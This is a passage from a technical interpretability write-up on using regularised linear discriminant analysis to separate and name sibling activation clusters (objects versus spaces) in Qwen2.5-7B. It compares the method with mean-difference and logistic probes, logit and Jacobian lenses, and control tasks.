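w·h > w·(m_T + m_S)/2 − log(n_T/n_S)

where n_T and n_S are the numbers of occurrences in the two clusters. With equal numbers the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies midway between the average scores. The log term is correct for w = Σ⁻¹δ as it stands, so anyone who rescales w must rescale this term too.

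Subtracting the sibling's mean from the target's also determines the sign of w. Target occurrences score higher on average because w·δ equals D², which is positive. Some software computes the axis differently and returns it with an arbitrary sign. In that case, the researcher should flip the vector if w·δ is negative.

### A two-dimensional example

Let two clusters of equal size have δ = (2, 0). Within each cluster both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 elsewhere, so

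w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2, −1.6)/0.36 ∝ (2, −1.6)

Along δ, the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the separation is 2.0. If the clusters are normal, a threshold midway between the means classifies 84% of occurrences correctly. Along w = (2, −1.6), the means are w·δ = 4 apart. The variance is 4 + 2.56 − 5.12 = 1.44, so the standard deviation is 1.2 and the separation is 4/1.2 = 3.33. Accuracy rises to 95%. The cosine similarity between w and δ is 0.78, an angle of about 39°.

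The second coordinate has the same mean in both clusters, so it can't tell them apart on its own. But it is positively correlated with the first coordinate within each cluster, so it can predict part of the first coordinate's spread. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first reduces the variance within each cluster from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the gap of 2 between the cluster means unchanged. The second coordinate's negative weight comes from this subtraction and doesn't mean that target activations are low on that coordinate.

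If the target instead has three times as many occurrences as the sibling, the threshold moves towards the sibling by log 3 ≈ 1.10, about a tenth of the gap between the average scores (D² = 11.1). The direction stays the same.

Cluster sizes can still change the direction if the clusters differ in shape. The usual estimate of Σ weights each cluster's covariance by its share of the occurrences. If the target has a correlation of 0.8 and the sibling has none, equal sizes give a pooled correlation of 0.4 and a direction of (1, −0.4). With nine target occurrences for every sibling occurrence, the direction becomes (1, −0.72), and with the proportions reversed it is (1, −0.08). For objects and spaces, the direction could therefore depend on how often the corpus mentions kitchens. Averaging the two covariances with equal weight avoids this but gives a noisier estimate when one cluster is small.

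### The procedure

1. Collect the activations of all target and sibling occurrences at the chosen layer. Split them by document into a part for fitting and a held-out part.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting the overall mean of the fitting part. On its own this shifts every score by the same amount and leaves w as it was, but it affects the next step.
3. Choose whether to divide each activation by its length, and treat the held-out activations in the same way.
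4. Estimate Σ. Subtract from each activation the mean of its own cluster, then compute the covariance of these residuals over both clusters together.
5. Regularise the estimate so that it has a stable inverse.
6. Solve the linear equations Σw = δ. This is faster than computing Σ⁻¹ and loses less precision.
7. Divide w by its length.
8. Score the held-out activations. Report the separation in standard deviations and the AUROC, the probability that a random target occurrence scores above a random sibling occurrence.

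AUROC is safer than accuracy when the clusters differ in size. If nine tenths of the occurrences are objects, a rule that always predicts "object" is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) provides some evidence for length normalisation. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted an LDA direction between harmful and safe prompts at every layer of several models, and passed the projections from all layers to a small classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, was 84.5 without normalisation, 85.1 with directions of length one, and 86.3 when the activations had length one as well. Raw lengths cause particular trouble in this design because the classifier compares projections from different layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt also appear to have normalised activations only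 when scoring, after fitting the directions to raw ones. The case for normalising is simpler for siblings from the Qwen tree. The clustering used centred vectors of length one, so LDA on the same vectors works in the space where the split was made. A direction fitted to raw activations could also reflect differences in length between the clusters.

Step 4 specifies residuals pooled over both clusters because some software libraries regularise each cluster's covariance separately. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) uses the pooled form for text embeddings and warns that the separate form fails with two examples per class. The two residuals in each class are then negatives of each other, so their outer products are identical. Methods such as Ledoit and Wolf's, which estimate sampling noise from how much the outer products vary, therefore estimate zero noise and apply no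 correction. Clusters with hundreds of occurrences don't have this problem, but they still benefit from pooling.

Mistakenly subtracting the overall mean in step 4, instead of the cluster means, doesn't change the direction. It adds a multiple of δδᵀ (the matrix whose entries are products of the coordinates of δ) to the covariance. Multiplying this extra matrix by any w gives a multiple of δ, so a w with Σw proportional to δ still solves the altered equations up to its length. However, the spread within the clusters appears too large, and an automatic method may choose a different amount of regularisation.

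### More dimensions than occurrences

An estimate of Σ from n occurrences has rank at most n − 2, because the residuals in each of the two clusters sum to zero. At the deepest level of the Qwen tree, two siblings together have about 980 training activations, so the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least 2,606 of the 3,584 dimensions and cannot be inverted.

The true variance in those dimensions is not zero, since the sample merely contains no variation there. Fisher's ratio takes the zeros at face value and becomes infinite along any such direction in which the means differ. Sadeghi and Becker work out what happens when one adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix I to Σ and lets λ shrink towards zero. Write δ as a sum of components along the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the axes of the cluster. After rescaling, the component along an axis with variance e is multiplied by

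λ / (e + λ)

which tends to zero if e is positive and equals one if e is zero. Only the part of δ outside the span of the residuals remains. Along this direction every fitted target occurrence has exactly the same score and every fitted sibling occurrence has another. It looks like a perfect discriminant, but new occurrences will have spread along it, and, as Sadeghi and Becker stress, it is not Fisher's direction.

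A hyperplane in 3,584 dimensions can separate 3,585 points in general position under any labelling, so it could separate the 980 activations perfectly even if their labels were assigned at random. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with 7,170 points, twice 3,585, a hyperplane can still separate the points under half of all possible labellings. For groups from word lists or other outside labels, separation on the fitting data is therefore not evidence of anything until n is well above 7,170.

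Having enough occurrences to invert Σ doesn't mean having enough to estimate it well. Objects and spaces have about 7,800 training activations together, roughly twice the number of dimensions. Suppose the true clusters were perfectly round, with variance 1 in every direction. According to standard results on random matrices, the estimated variances along the axes of 7,800 independent normal points would still range from about 0.10 to 2.8. LDA divides by these numbers, so it gives far too much weight to directions in which the sample happened to vary little. Even if δ were known exactly, the fitted direction would on average reach only a fraction of about

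√(1 − d/n)

of the best possible separation D. That is 74% for n = 7,800, and close to nothing when n is barely above d.

The clustering post assigned all 25 million activations to its clusters, so a researcher can use more than the training sample. At the level of objects and spaces, there are about 195,000 activations per pair of siblings, which would raise the fraction to 99%. At the deepest level, there are about 24,000 per pair, enough for 92%. These percentages are too optimistic because the calculation assumes that occurrences from the same document are independent. For rare words, or for lists of only a few words, there may be no larger sample.

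### Regularising the covariance

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a round one that has the same total variance:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + ατI

where τ is the average variance per coordinate and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the same formula to keep directions of nearly zero variance from inflating Fisher's score. Adding λI to Σ, known as a ridge, gives the same directions, with λ = ατ/(1 − α). An α of one half therefore corresponds to λ = τ. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the mean difference.

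Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula for choosing α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, summed over its entries. This is convenient and usually sensible, but the matrix with the smallest expected error may not give the best direction. The formula also assumes independent observations. Many occurrences from the same documents will make the covariance estimate seem more precise than it is, so the formula will shrink it too little.

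Alternatively, one can try several values of λ and keep the one that best separates a further set of documents. Sadeghi and Becker did something close to this for the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tried 13 values from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ, with fewer examples than dimensions. In all six combinations of model and concept, held-out AUROC was highest near λ = τ, where it reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

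The table sets the two-dimensional example, where Σ is known exactly, beside results from Mohammad and Bayazıt, who had to estimate it.

| Method | Separation in the example | F1 on Llama-3.1-8B | F1 with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse, no regularisation | 3.33 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 2.77 (taking α = ½) | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| Fixed ridge | 2.77 (taking λ = 1) | 86.0 | 81.7 |
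| Diagonal covariance | 2.00 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Mean difference | 2.00 | 85.8 | – |
| First principal component only | 1.35 | – | – |

The full inverse works best when Σ is known, but it does worst when Σ has to be estimated. Its F1 was 61.3, below the 77.2 that Mohammad and Bayazıt obtained with random directions. Lack of data may not fully explain this, because the full training set seems to have held more than 10,000 prompts and Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 dimensions. Near-duplicate prompts or low-precision arithmetic might have contributed.

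The two kinds of shrinkage perform similarly. With 100 samples, the fixed ridge scored about two points higher than Ledoit–Wolf, although Mohammad and Bayazıt write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce. Their ridge of 0.01 may have been a lucky value. Sadeghi and Becker report a τ of about 0.01 for the middle layer they studied in the same Llama model, so the ridge was close to λ = τ if both teams scaled the covariance the same way. In Gemma, where τ was between 4,000 and 7,000, the same ridge would have had practically no effect. Stating λ as a multiple of τ is therefore better.

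A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero, so each weight is the mean difference in that coordinate divided by its variance. It needs little data. In the example, it misses the correlation that made LDA useful and returns the mean difference. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments, it scored 0.3 to 0.6 points below the mean difference on all three models they tested. It is also questionable in principle, because the individual coordinates have no special status and a different choice of axes would change which correlations it discards.

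Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. A researcher can keep the first hundred or so, which is few enough to estimate a covariance reliably, and apply LDA within them. However, this may discard a low-variance direction that the separation depends on. In the example, the spread of the two coordinates largely cancels in the lower-variance component. Discarding that component leaves a separation of 1.35 and an accuracy of 75%, worse than the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark saw a related problem when they took activations at the last word of a statement instead of at the punctuation after it. The leading components then sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as "China", rather than by whether they were true. With noun clusters, frequent words could take up the leading components in the same way.

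The pseudo-inverse inverts Σ along the axes where the estimated variance is positive and ignores the others. It keeps the part of δ inside the span of the residuals, whereas a ridge that shrinks to zero keeps the part outside it. The resulting directions are orthogonal, although either could be described as LDA without regularisation. A program that applies the pseudo-inverse to the total covariance, computed around the overall mean, instead of Σ also returns the part outside. The pseudo-inverse is least reliable when n is close to d, because some of the positive variances are then tiny and dividing by them magnifies noise.

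For sibling clusters, shrinkage with λ chosen on separate documents seems the best default. It doesn't require choosing how many components to keep, and it includes the mean difference as a limiting case, which is useful if the covariance doesn't help.

### A few very large coordinates

In some language models, a handful of residual-stream coordinates are far larger than the others. The unregularised inverse and the diagonal covariance both correct for these differences in scale. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 divides its weight by 100 and leaves every score unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

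Shrinkage towards τI does not have this property. Suppose 3,580 coordinates have variance 1 and the remaining four have variance 10,000. The average variance τ is then about 12. Shrinking halfway has the same effect as adding 12 to every variance. This hardly changes the four large variances, but it reduces a correlation of 0.8 between two ordinary coordinates to 0.06. The method then effectively uses the mean difference for nearly all coordinates, even though the researcher did not choose this.

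The large coordinates affect PCA more directly, because they supply the first components whether or not they help to separate the clusters. They also affect the pseudo-inverse, because software usually treats any variance below some fraction of the largest variance as zero, and the large coordinates raise that cut-off. Length normalisation doesn't fix either problem, because it divides all coordinates of an activation by the same number, which the large coordinates mostly determine.

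The mean difference is the most sensitive to noise in a high-variance coordinate. With 490 occurrences in each cluster and a standard deviation of 100, the two means will differ by about 6 in that coordinate by chance, which could swamp real differences of 1 or 2 in other coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that does not help to detect the concept. They don't trace it to particular coordinates, but Gemma's activations at that layer have a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in Llama and 40 in Qwen.

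A simple precaution is to divide each coordinate by its within-cluster standard deviation before shrinking. The resulting weights apply to the rescaled coordinates, and dividing each weight by the same standard deviation gives the direction in the original space. Without this second division, the cosine similarity between this direction and one fitted to unscaled activations is meaningless.

### When LDA and the mean difference agree

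*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the LDA direction coincides with the mean difference if both clusters have the same spherical covariance. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) prove a necessary and sufficient condition, assuming that Σ is positive definite, which means the clusters have some spread in every direction.

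By the first part of the lemma, the two directions coincide exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that the means differ along one of the cluster's own axes. If Σδ = eδ, then Σ⁻¹δ = δ/e, which points the same way as δ. Conversely, if Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ, multiplying by Σ shows that Σδ is also a multiple of δ. In the two-dimensional example, the axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and δ = (2, 0) lies along neither. If δ had pointed along either axis, LDA would have given the same direction.

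The second part of the lemma gives a guarantee for all other cases:

cosine similarity of w and δ ≥ 1/κ

where κ, the condition number, is the largest variance along any axis divided by the smallest. The example has variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so κ = 9 and the guarantee is 0.11, far below the actual 0.78. One can sharpen the bound to 2√κ/(1 + κ), a known result about positive definite matrices, which gives 0.60 here. It promises at least 0.94 for κ = 2 but only 0.02 for κ = 10,000. The two directions are therefore sure to be close only if the clusters are nearly round.

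Pham and colleagues add that a ridge lowers the condition number, and conclude that LDA and the mean difference become strongly correlated unless the spread is extremely uneven. This is true of the regularised direction, but partly because the ridge itself turns w towards δ, so the agreement doesn't show that δ is close to the best direction for the true Σ. Their steering vectors come from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, far fewer than the models have dimensions, so without a ridge the lemma wouldn't apply to them.

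Measurements suggest that the LDA direction and the mean difference can be far apart in practice. Near the settings where Sadeghi and Becker's probes worked best, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments, replacing LDA with the mean difference lowered F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, but their classifier combined the projections from every layer, which could probably compensate for a poorer direction at any one of them. The first result is more relevant to how well a single direction separates two clusters at one layer, though neither experiment used sibling clusters.

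w and δ may well agree better for siblings from k-means than for these concepts. When k-means cuts a single elongated normal cloud across its longest axis, the means of the halves differ along that axis. The cut reduces the variance along the axis without changing the rest of the covariance, so the axis remains an eigenvector and the lemma's condition holds exactly. We would therefore expect a cosine similarity near 1 between w and δ even from an arbitrary cut through a structureless cloud, so it should not be taken as evidence that the two clusters are real.

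The covariance correction may also help less on text that differs from the fitting data. Marks and Tegmark applied it only when testing on held-out statements from the training dataset, and used the plain mean difference on other datasets. The correction removes the spread found in the fitting data, but the spread may have a different shape in other kinds of text. A direction fitted on general web documents might therefore lose some of its advantage on source code.

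### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the probability that an occurrence belongs to the target as

P(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Unlike LDA, it makes no assumption about how the activations themselves are distributed. For two normal clusters with a shared covariance, the log ratio of the densities is linear in h, so the logistic model is exactly right. With unlimited data it then finds the same direction as LDA. Marks and Tegmark prove this by whitening the clusters, which makes them round, so that the best direction is the mean difference, and then converting back.

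The equivalence fails when a hyperplane separates the fitting data perfectly. Making w longer then always raises the probability of the labels, so the weights grow without limit unless a penalty limits their size. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction tends to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest empty strip between the groups. That direction depends only on the few occurrences at the edges of the strip, while LDA uses all of them through the means and the covariance. Perfect separation is normal in high dimension with few occurrences, as Cover's result implies, and for k-means siblings it is normal at any sample size.

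Directions that depend on so few points are likely to be unstable. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), mean differences fitted on two halves of the data agreed better than logistic probe weights did. For English in one model, agreement was 0.79 for mean differences and 0.33 for probe weights. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because it used the layers where mean differences agreed best. It also does not show where between the two a well-regularised LDA direction would fall.

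For k-means siblings, accuracy on the cluster labels is a poor way to choose between LDA and its alternatives. In the space where k-means made the split, the mean difference δ with a midway threshold gives the k-means boundary, so it reproduces the labels without error. LDA can at best match it when its direction differs from δ. LDA can still have a higher Fisher ratio, because that ratio measures the gap between the mean scores relative to the spread of the scores, not the number of errors. Labels from outside the clustering allow a fair comparison because they give neither direction a built-in advantage.

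## Reading the direction in terms of tokens and words

An LDA direction in Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers that mean little individually. Researchers hope to interpret it through the score w·h, a single number it gives each token occurrence. A reader can sort held-out nouns by this score, examine both ends of the ranking and the region around the threshold, and propose a name such as "objects rather than spaces". To test the name, a second person or a language model uses it to label nouns in new text without seeing the scores. The AUROC then measures how well the scores agree with those labels. A rival name, such as "not preceded by a preposition", needs the same test, because a wrong name can also do much better than chance.

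### Extreme and borderline examples

Most people would start with the top twenty occurrences, but about two thirds of their distance above the midway threshold comes from variation within the objects cluster. In the full Qwen sample this cluster has about 98,000 members, so if its scores are normally distributed, the twentieth-highest is about 3.5 standard deviations above the cluster's mean. The mean itself is only 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold in the two-dimensional example, where the separation was 3.33.

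Interpreting the direction from its highest-scoring objects does no harm if the clusters are normally distributed with the same covariance. On average, those objects then differ from their cluster's mean exactly along δ, the difference between the two cluster means, so they exaggerate how the clusters differ. But real clusters have unusual members. If the top twenty objects all come from one kitchenware catalogue, a reader may name the direction after catalogues. Drawing a few examples from each tenth of the ranking shows whether the name also fits ordinary members.

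Occurrences near the threshold help in choosing between names for the direction. A car is an object, but people can also be inside it. Suppose "car" scores lower in "she slept in the car" than in "she sold the car". The score then depends on more than the word itself, but the difference might come only from the preposition. "There was a dent in the car" helps to separate the effect of the preposition from that of the car's role, because it has the same preposition but the car is an object rather than a place someone is in.

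### Filter and pattern

The individual weights in w are harder to interpret than the scores. In the two-dimensional example, the weight of −1.6 only cancelled noise that the two coordinates share.

Brain researchers have the same problem when they train a classifier on many electrodes and want to know which ones pick up the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a case with two electrodes. The first records the signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size even though the second electrode records no signal. In their LDA example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

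Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a hidden quantity s contributes to the data, and a backward model estimates that quantity from the data:

h = a·s + noise (forward)

ŝ = w·h (backward)

They call w the filter and a the pattern. A filter has to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight does not show which of the two it is for. For a single estimated quantity, the filter's pattern is proportional to the covariance between the data and the estimate, which is the data's covariance matrix multiplied by w.

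With the within-cluster covariance, the pattern of an LDA direction is

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ

For w = (2, −1.6), the first coordinate of Σw is 2 − 1.28 = 0.72 and the second is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, so the pattern correctly points along the first coordinate. Haufe and colleagues use the total covariance, which only adds a multiple of δ and so doesn't change the pattern's direction. The researcher already had δ before fitting LDA. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that LDA predicts the label better than separate analyses of each channel but is no more interpretable.

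Shrinkage makes the equality inexact. With λ = 1 in the example, w is proportional to (1, −0.4), which cancels only part of the shared noise. If the clusters are equally large, the covariance between the activations and this score is proportional to (1.68, 0.4), about 13° away from δ. This covariance correctly describes the regularised score, which tends to rise with the second coordinate, but it doesn't describe how the clusters differ.

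The mean difference δ is the average difference between target activations and sibling activations. The LDA direction w gives the weights to apply to the coordinates of a new activation to tell which cluster it belongs to. The right vector for ranking occurrences is w, while δ is the right one to compare with the vectors that a model adds to its residual stream.

Patterns also tend to be more stable than filters. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels each, in which the signal made up a tenth of the data. The patterns they derived from linear classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The correlations for the filters were 0.44 without regularisation and 0.65 to 0.76 with it, because filters depend on the noise, which differed between data sets. Haufe and colleagues add that a pattern may not be worth interpreting if its filter predicts new data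 poorly.

Two directions can both predict almost perfectly and still differ. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares two such directions for distinguishing reasoning from memorisation, the mean difference and the weights of a trained probe, across a model's 28 layers. Both had an AUROC of about 0.99 at the first layer and reached 1 later. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.85 and fell to a little over 0.75 near layer 15, an angle of about 40°. The paper treats this as close agreement, but two directions 40° apart can have quite different nearest tokens.

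### Projection onto the vocabulary

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Researchers read a direction this way by taking its dot product with each unembedding vector and listing the vocabulary entries with the highest and lowest values. Leaving normalisation aside, adding δ to the last activation would change the logit of entry t by u_t·δ, where u_t is the entry's unembedding vector. This justifies the method only for a vector that one adds, so it applies to δ and not to w.

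The list also describes the next token, so the object end may contain words that tend to follow object nouns instead of the nouns themselves.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) applies the logit lens to the weights of probes for importance in a model's reasoning. The resulting tokens made no sense at any layer. At layer 7, the top ones included ".fm", "akus" and "idad". The paper suggests that the probes don't use easily interpretable vocabulary directions. But probe weights are filters, so the corresponding patterns might have given more meaningful tokens. Importance may also be a property that no single next token expresses.

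The logit lens is also misleading in early layers because training fits the unembedding to the last layer's activations, and earlier activations are distributed differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the covariances of two layers' activations differ more the further apart the layers are, often with a sharp change at the last layer. The logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The tuned lens reduces this bias by learning a matrix and an offset for each layer and applying them to that layer's activations before the unembedding.

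*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top thousand, so a random draw would give the same result. With the tuned lens, frequent tokens ranked highest instead. Neither set of top tokens would help name a direction between objects and spaces.

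*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the plain logit lens strongly predicts where adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, despite the mismatch between layers. The lens also can't memorise the labels as a probe can, because it involves no training. An intelligible list of tokens is therefore better evidence for a direction's name than an unintelligible list is against it.

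A newer method, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues, takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a matrix of how fast each output number changes with each input number. The lens takes the Jacobian from a chosen layer to the final residual stream, averages it over many prompts and positions, and combines it with the unembedding matrix. This gives every vocabulary entry a vector at the chosen layer.

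Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used this lens on a mean difference in Qwen3-32B. For each of 31 languages, they subtracted the model's mean activation when playing other characters from its mean activation as the default assistant. They ranked tokens by dot product with the resulting direction, then rebuilt the direction from a small set of token vectors with non-negative weights. The first vector chosen was the one for "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and for "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others.

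Yoo and colleagues conclude that most of the directions still encode the assistant, but few people who saw only "subsidies" would connect that direction with an assistant. There were also large differences between the directions that were not visible in the tokens. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two independent extractions had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Similar token lists are therefore weak evidence that two directions are the same.

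The Jacobian lens can also be unreliable in early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that its readings there can reflect the current token's embedding or an uneven spread of the vocabulary vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B this effect was largely gone by layer 4, but the depth differs between models, so a researcher would have to find where it ends in Qwen before relying on the lens.

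### Nearest autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of directions, many of which a person or a language model has already described from examples. A researcher can find the directions nearest to δ and use their descriptions to label it. Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector, which helps determine whether the feature is present, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The encoder vector acts as a filter and the decoder vector as a pattern, so the decoder vectors are the appropriate comparison for δ.

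Even a meaningless direction has a nearest feature. If 65,536 decoder vectors were spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the closest one, so a similarity of 0.1 does not justify applying that feature's description to the direction. The difference between two siblings may also combine several features, in which case no single feature will be close to it.

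One can also compare which features are active. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of single attention heads, using texts that described classes of animals without naming them. They compared the 32 features most active at the class word, such as "reptile", with the 32 most often active in texts about that class. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Features common to all animals count towards these totals, so for siblings the overlap between "reptile" and texts about fish would matter just as much.

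### The invariant-subspace argument

Saurez and colleagues also argue that the architecture of transformers makes interpretable directions necessary. Transformers pass information on through linear maps. The unembedding is one such map, and attention uses another to carry information between positions. Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if it meets two conditions:

1. At least two different contexts share a value of the feature.
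2. There is a fixed vector φ such that φ·Wh(c) = g(f(c)) in every context c, where W is the linear map, h(c) the activation, f(c) the feature's value and g any function that turns values into numbers.

Their theorem states that the relevant part of the activation then lies in a subspace that is the same in all contexts. The proof sets v = Wᵀφ, which turns the second condition into v·h(c) = g(f(c)). Two contexts with the same feature value have the same projection on v, so their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to v. Each activation is the sum of a relevant part, which accounts for its projection on v, and a remainder orthogonal to v. The relevant parts span this subspace. Saurez and colleagues argue that the subspace is a single direction for a feature with two values.

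However, the theorem also applies to an arbitrary direction. Let v consist of 3,584 random numbers, and define a feature as the score v·h(c). Two texts that differ only after the token in question satisfy the first condition, because the model processes text from left to right and computes the same activation for that token in both. The unembedding matrix has more than 150,000 rows and almost certainly spans all 3,584 dimensions, so some φ satisfies Wᵀφ = v, and the second condition holds at the last layer. The theorem then gives the line along v as an invariant subspace. The proof constructs this subspace from the vector used to compute the feature, so the result holds whether the feature is a property the model represents or an arbitrary separator.

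If the feature is instead the label "object" or "space", a realistic LDA direction fails the second condition. That condition would require all objects to share one score and all spaces to share another, but real scores vary within each cluster. Only the overfitted direction from the previous section gives identical scores within each cluster, and only on the data used to fit it.

The argument also doesn't distinguish filters from patterns. In the earlier noun example, being an object adds (1, 0) and being plural adds (1, 1). The vector that measures "object" is (1, −1), so the theorem gives the line along (1, −1), although the model adds (1, 0). Later in the paper, Saurez and colleagues use one direction both to measure a feature and to add it to an activation.

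Their experiment supports a more modest claim. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe also succeeded in some runs, where the model had arranged the numbers in a circle. A model with a non-linear output layer can therefore learn representations that a linear probe largely misses. Every layer of a language model contains an MLP, so the linear unembedding alone doesn't guarantee that a property at layer 20 has a direction.

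Saurez and colleagues also use words as reference points, which may help test a name. They took the activation at "France", subtracted the average over the country names in the test, and used the result to recognise descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head in Llama 3 8B, this method assigned 83% of descriptions to the right one of five countries without any training, but only 52% of sentences to the right one of six emotions. Choosing the best head inflates both figures. For the noun clusters, one could subtract the activation at "space" from the activation at "object" and check whether the difference is closer to δ than the differences for other pairs of candidate names.

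### Word length and other surface properties

A name for a direction can predict scores well even if the direction tracks something simpler, such as a word's length, frequency or position in the document. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving pairs of words related in the same way, such as Austria and Vienna, and Switzerland and Bern. If a model represents "capital of" as a single direction, the difference in activations should be parallel for the two pairs, and the four activations should form a parallelogram or at least a trapezoid. In Gemma-2-2b they were typically far from either shape. At layer 0, the first principal component of such differences mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

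Li and colleagues used LDA to remove such distractor directions. Each cluster contained the differences between paired words for one relation, such as country to capital. LDA keeps the directions along which relations differ from one another much more than pairs within a relation do. Word length varies greatly among country–capital pairs, so LDA gave it little weight. After the projection, the plotted clusters are much tighter, and the shapes are much closer to parallelograms and trapezoids. Part of this improvement arises because LDA chooses directions that make the labelled clusters tight, so word pairs left out of the fit would provide a stronger test. Li and colleagues could not always tell what the discarded directions represented.

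LDA suppresses a surface property only if the property varies within the clusters and has similar averages in both. With siblings, it can do the opposite. Suppose the objects and spaces differ by 2 in a component for the property of interest, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.5 in a component for word length, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the components are uncorrelated, then

δ = (2, 0.5)

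w = (2/1², 0.5/0.1²) = (2, 50)

Word length separates the clusters by 5 standard deviations, compared with 2 for the property of interest. The LDA direction therefore reflects length almost entirely, while δ still points mostly along the property. Before naming a direction, it helps to compare the clusters' average word length, frequency and position, and to check whether the scores rise or fall with these quantities within each cluster.

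### Control tasks and matched words

Word identity is a harder confound to rule out, because the words for objects and spaces are mostly different. A classifier could separate them just by learning a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb without any information about its role in the sentence.

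Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far such memorisation can go. Their control tasks give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In a control task for parts of speech, "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed on a control task only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

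Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, describes the control as random labels for inputs, but each word must also keep its label. If the labels changed at random from one occurrence to the next, no probe could predict them on held-out data, and the test would detect only overfitting.

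To adapt the control to nouns, a researcher would randomly assign each noun to "object" or "space", fit LDA with the same amount of data and shrinkage as before, and test it on further occurrences of the same nouns. With 500 nouns, there are only 500 different embeddings at layer 0, few enough for a hyperplane to separate them under any assignment of the two labels. A linear probe could be perfect on the control task however many occurrences there were, so perfect accuracy on the real labels would be no evidence that the embeddings represent objects as a group.

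*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be trivial and unlike natural language, since a look-up table can solve them by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. The control therefore measures both how accessible word identity is in the activations and how much a probe can memorise. Low selectivity shows only that word identity could explain a separation.

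For k-means siblings, a useful baseline is a look-up table that assigns each noun to the cluster containing most of its occurrences. If the table reproduced 98% of the cluster labels, context would contribute very little to the split. The direction could still represent whether a noun names an object, since that depends largely on the word itself. The researcher can test this on nouns left out of the fit, as with word lists.

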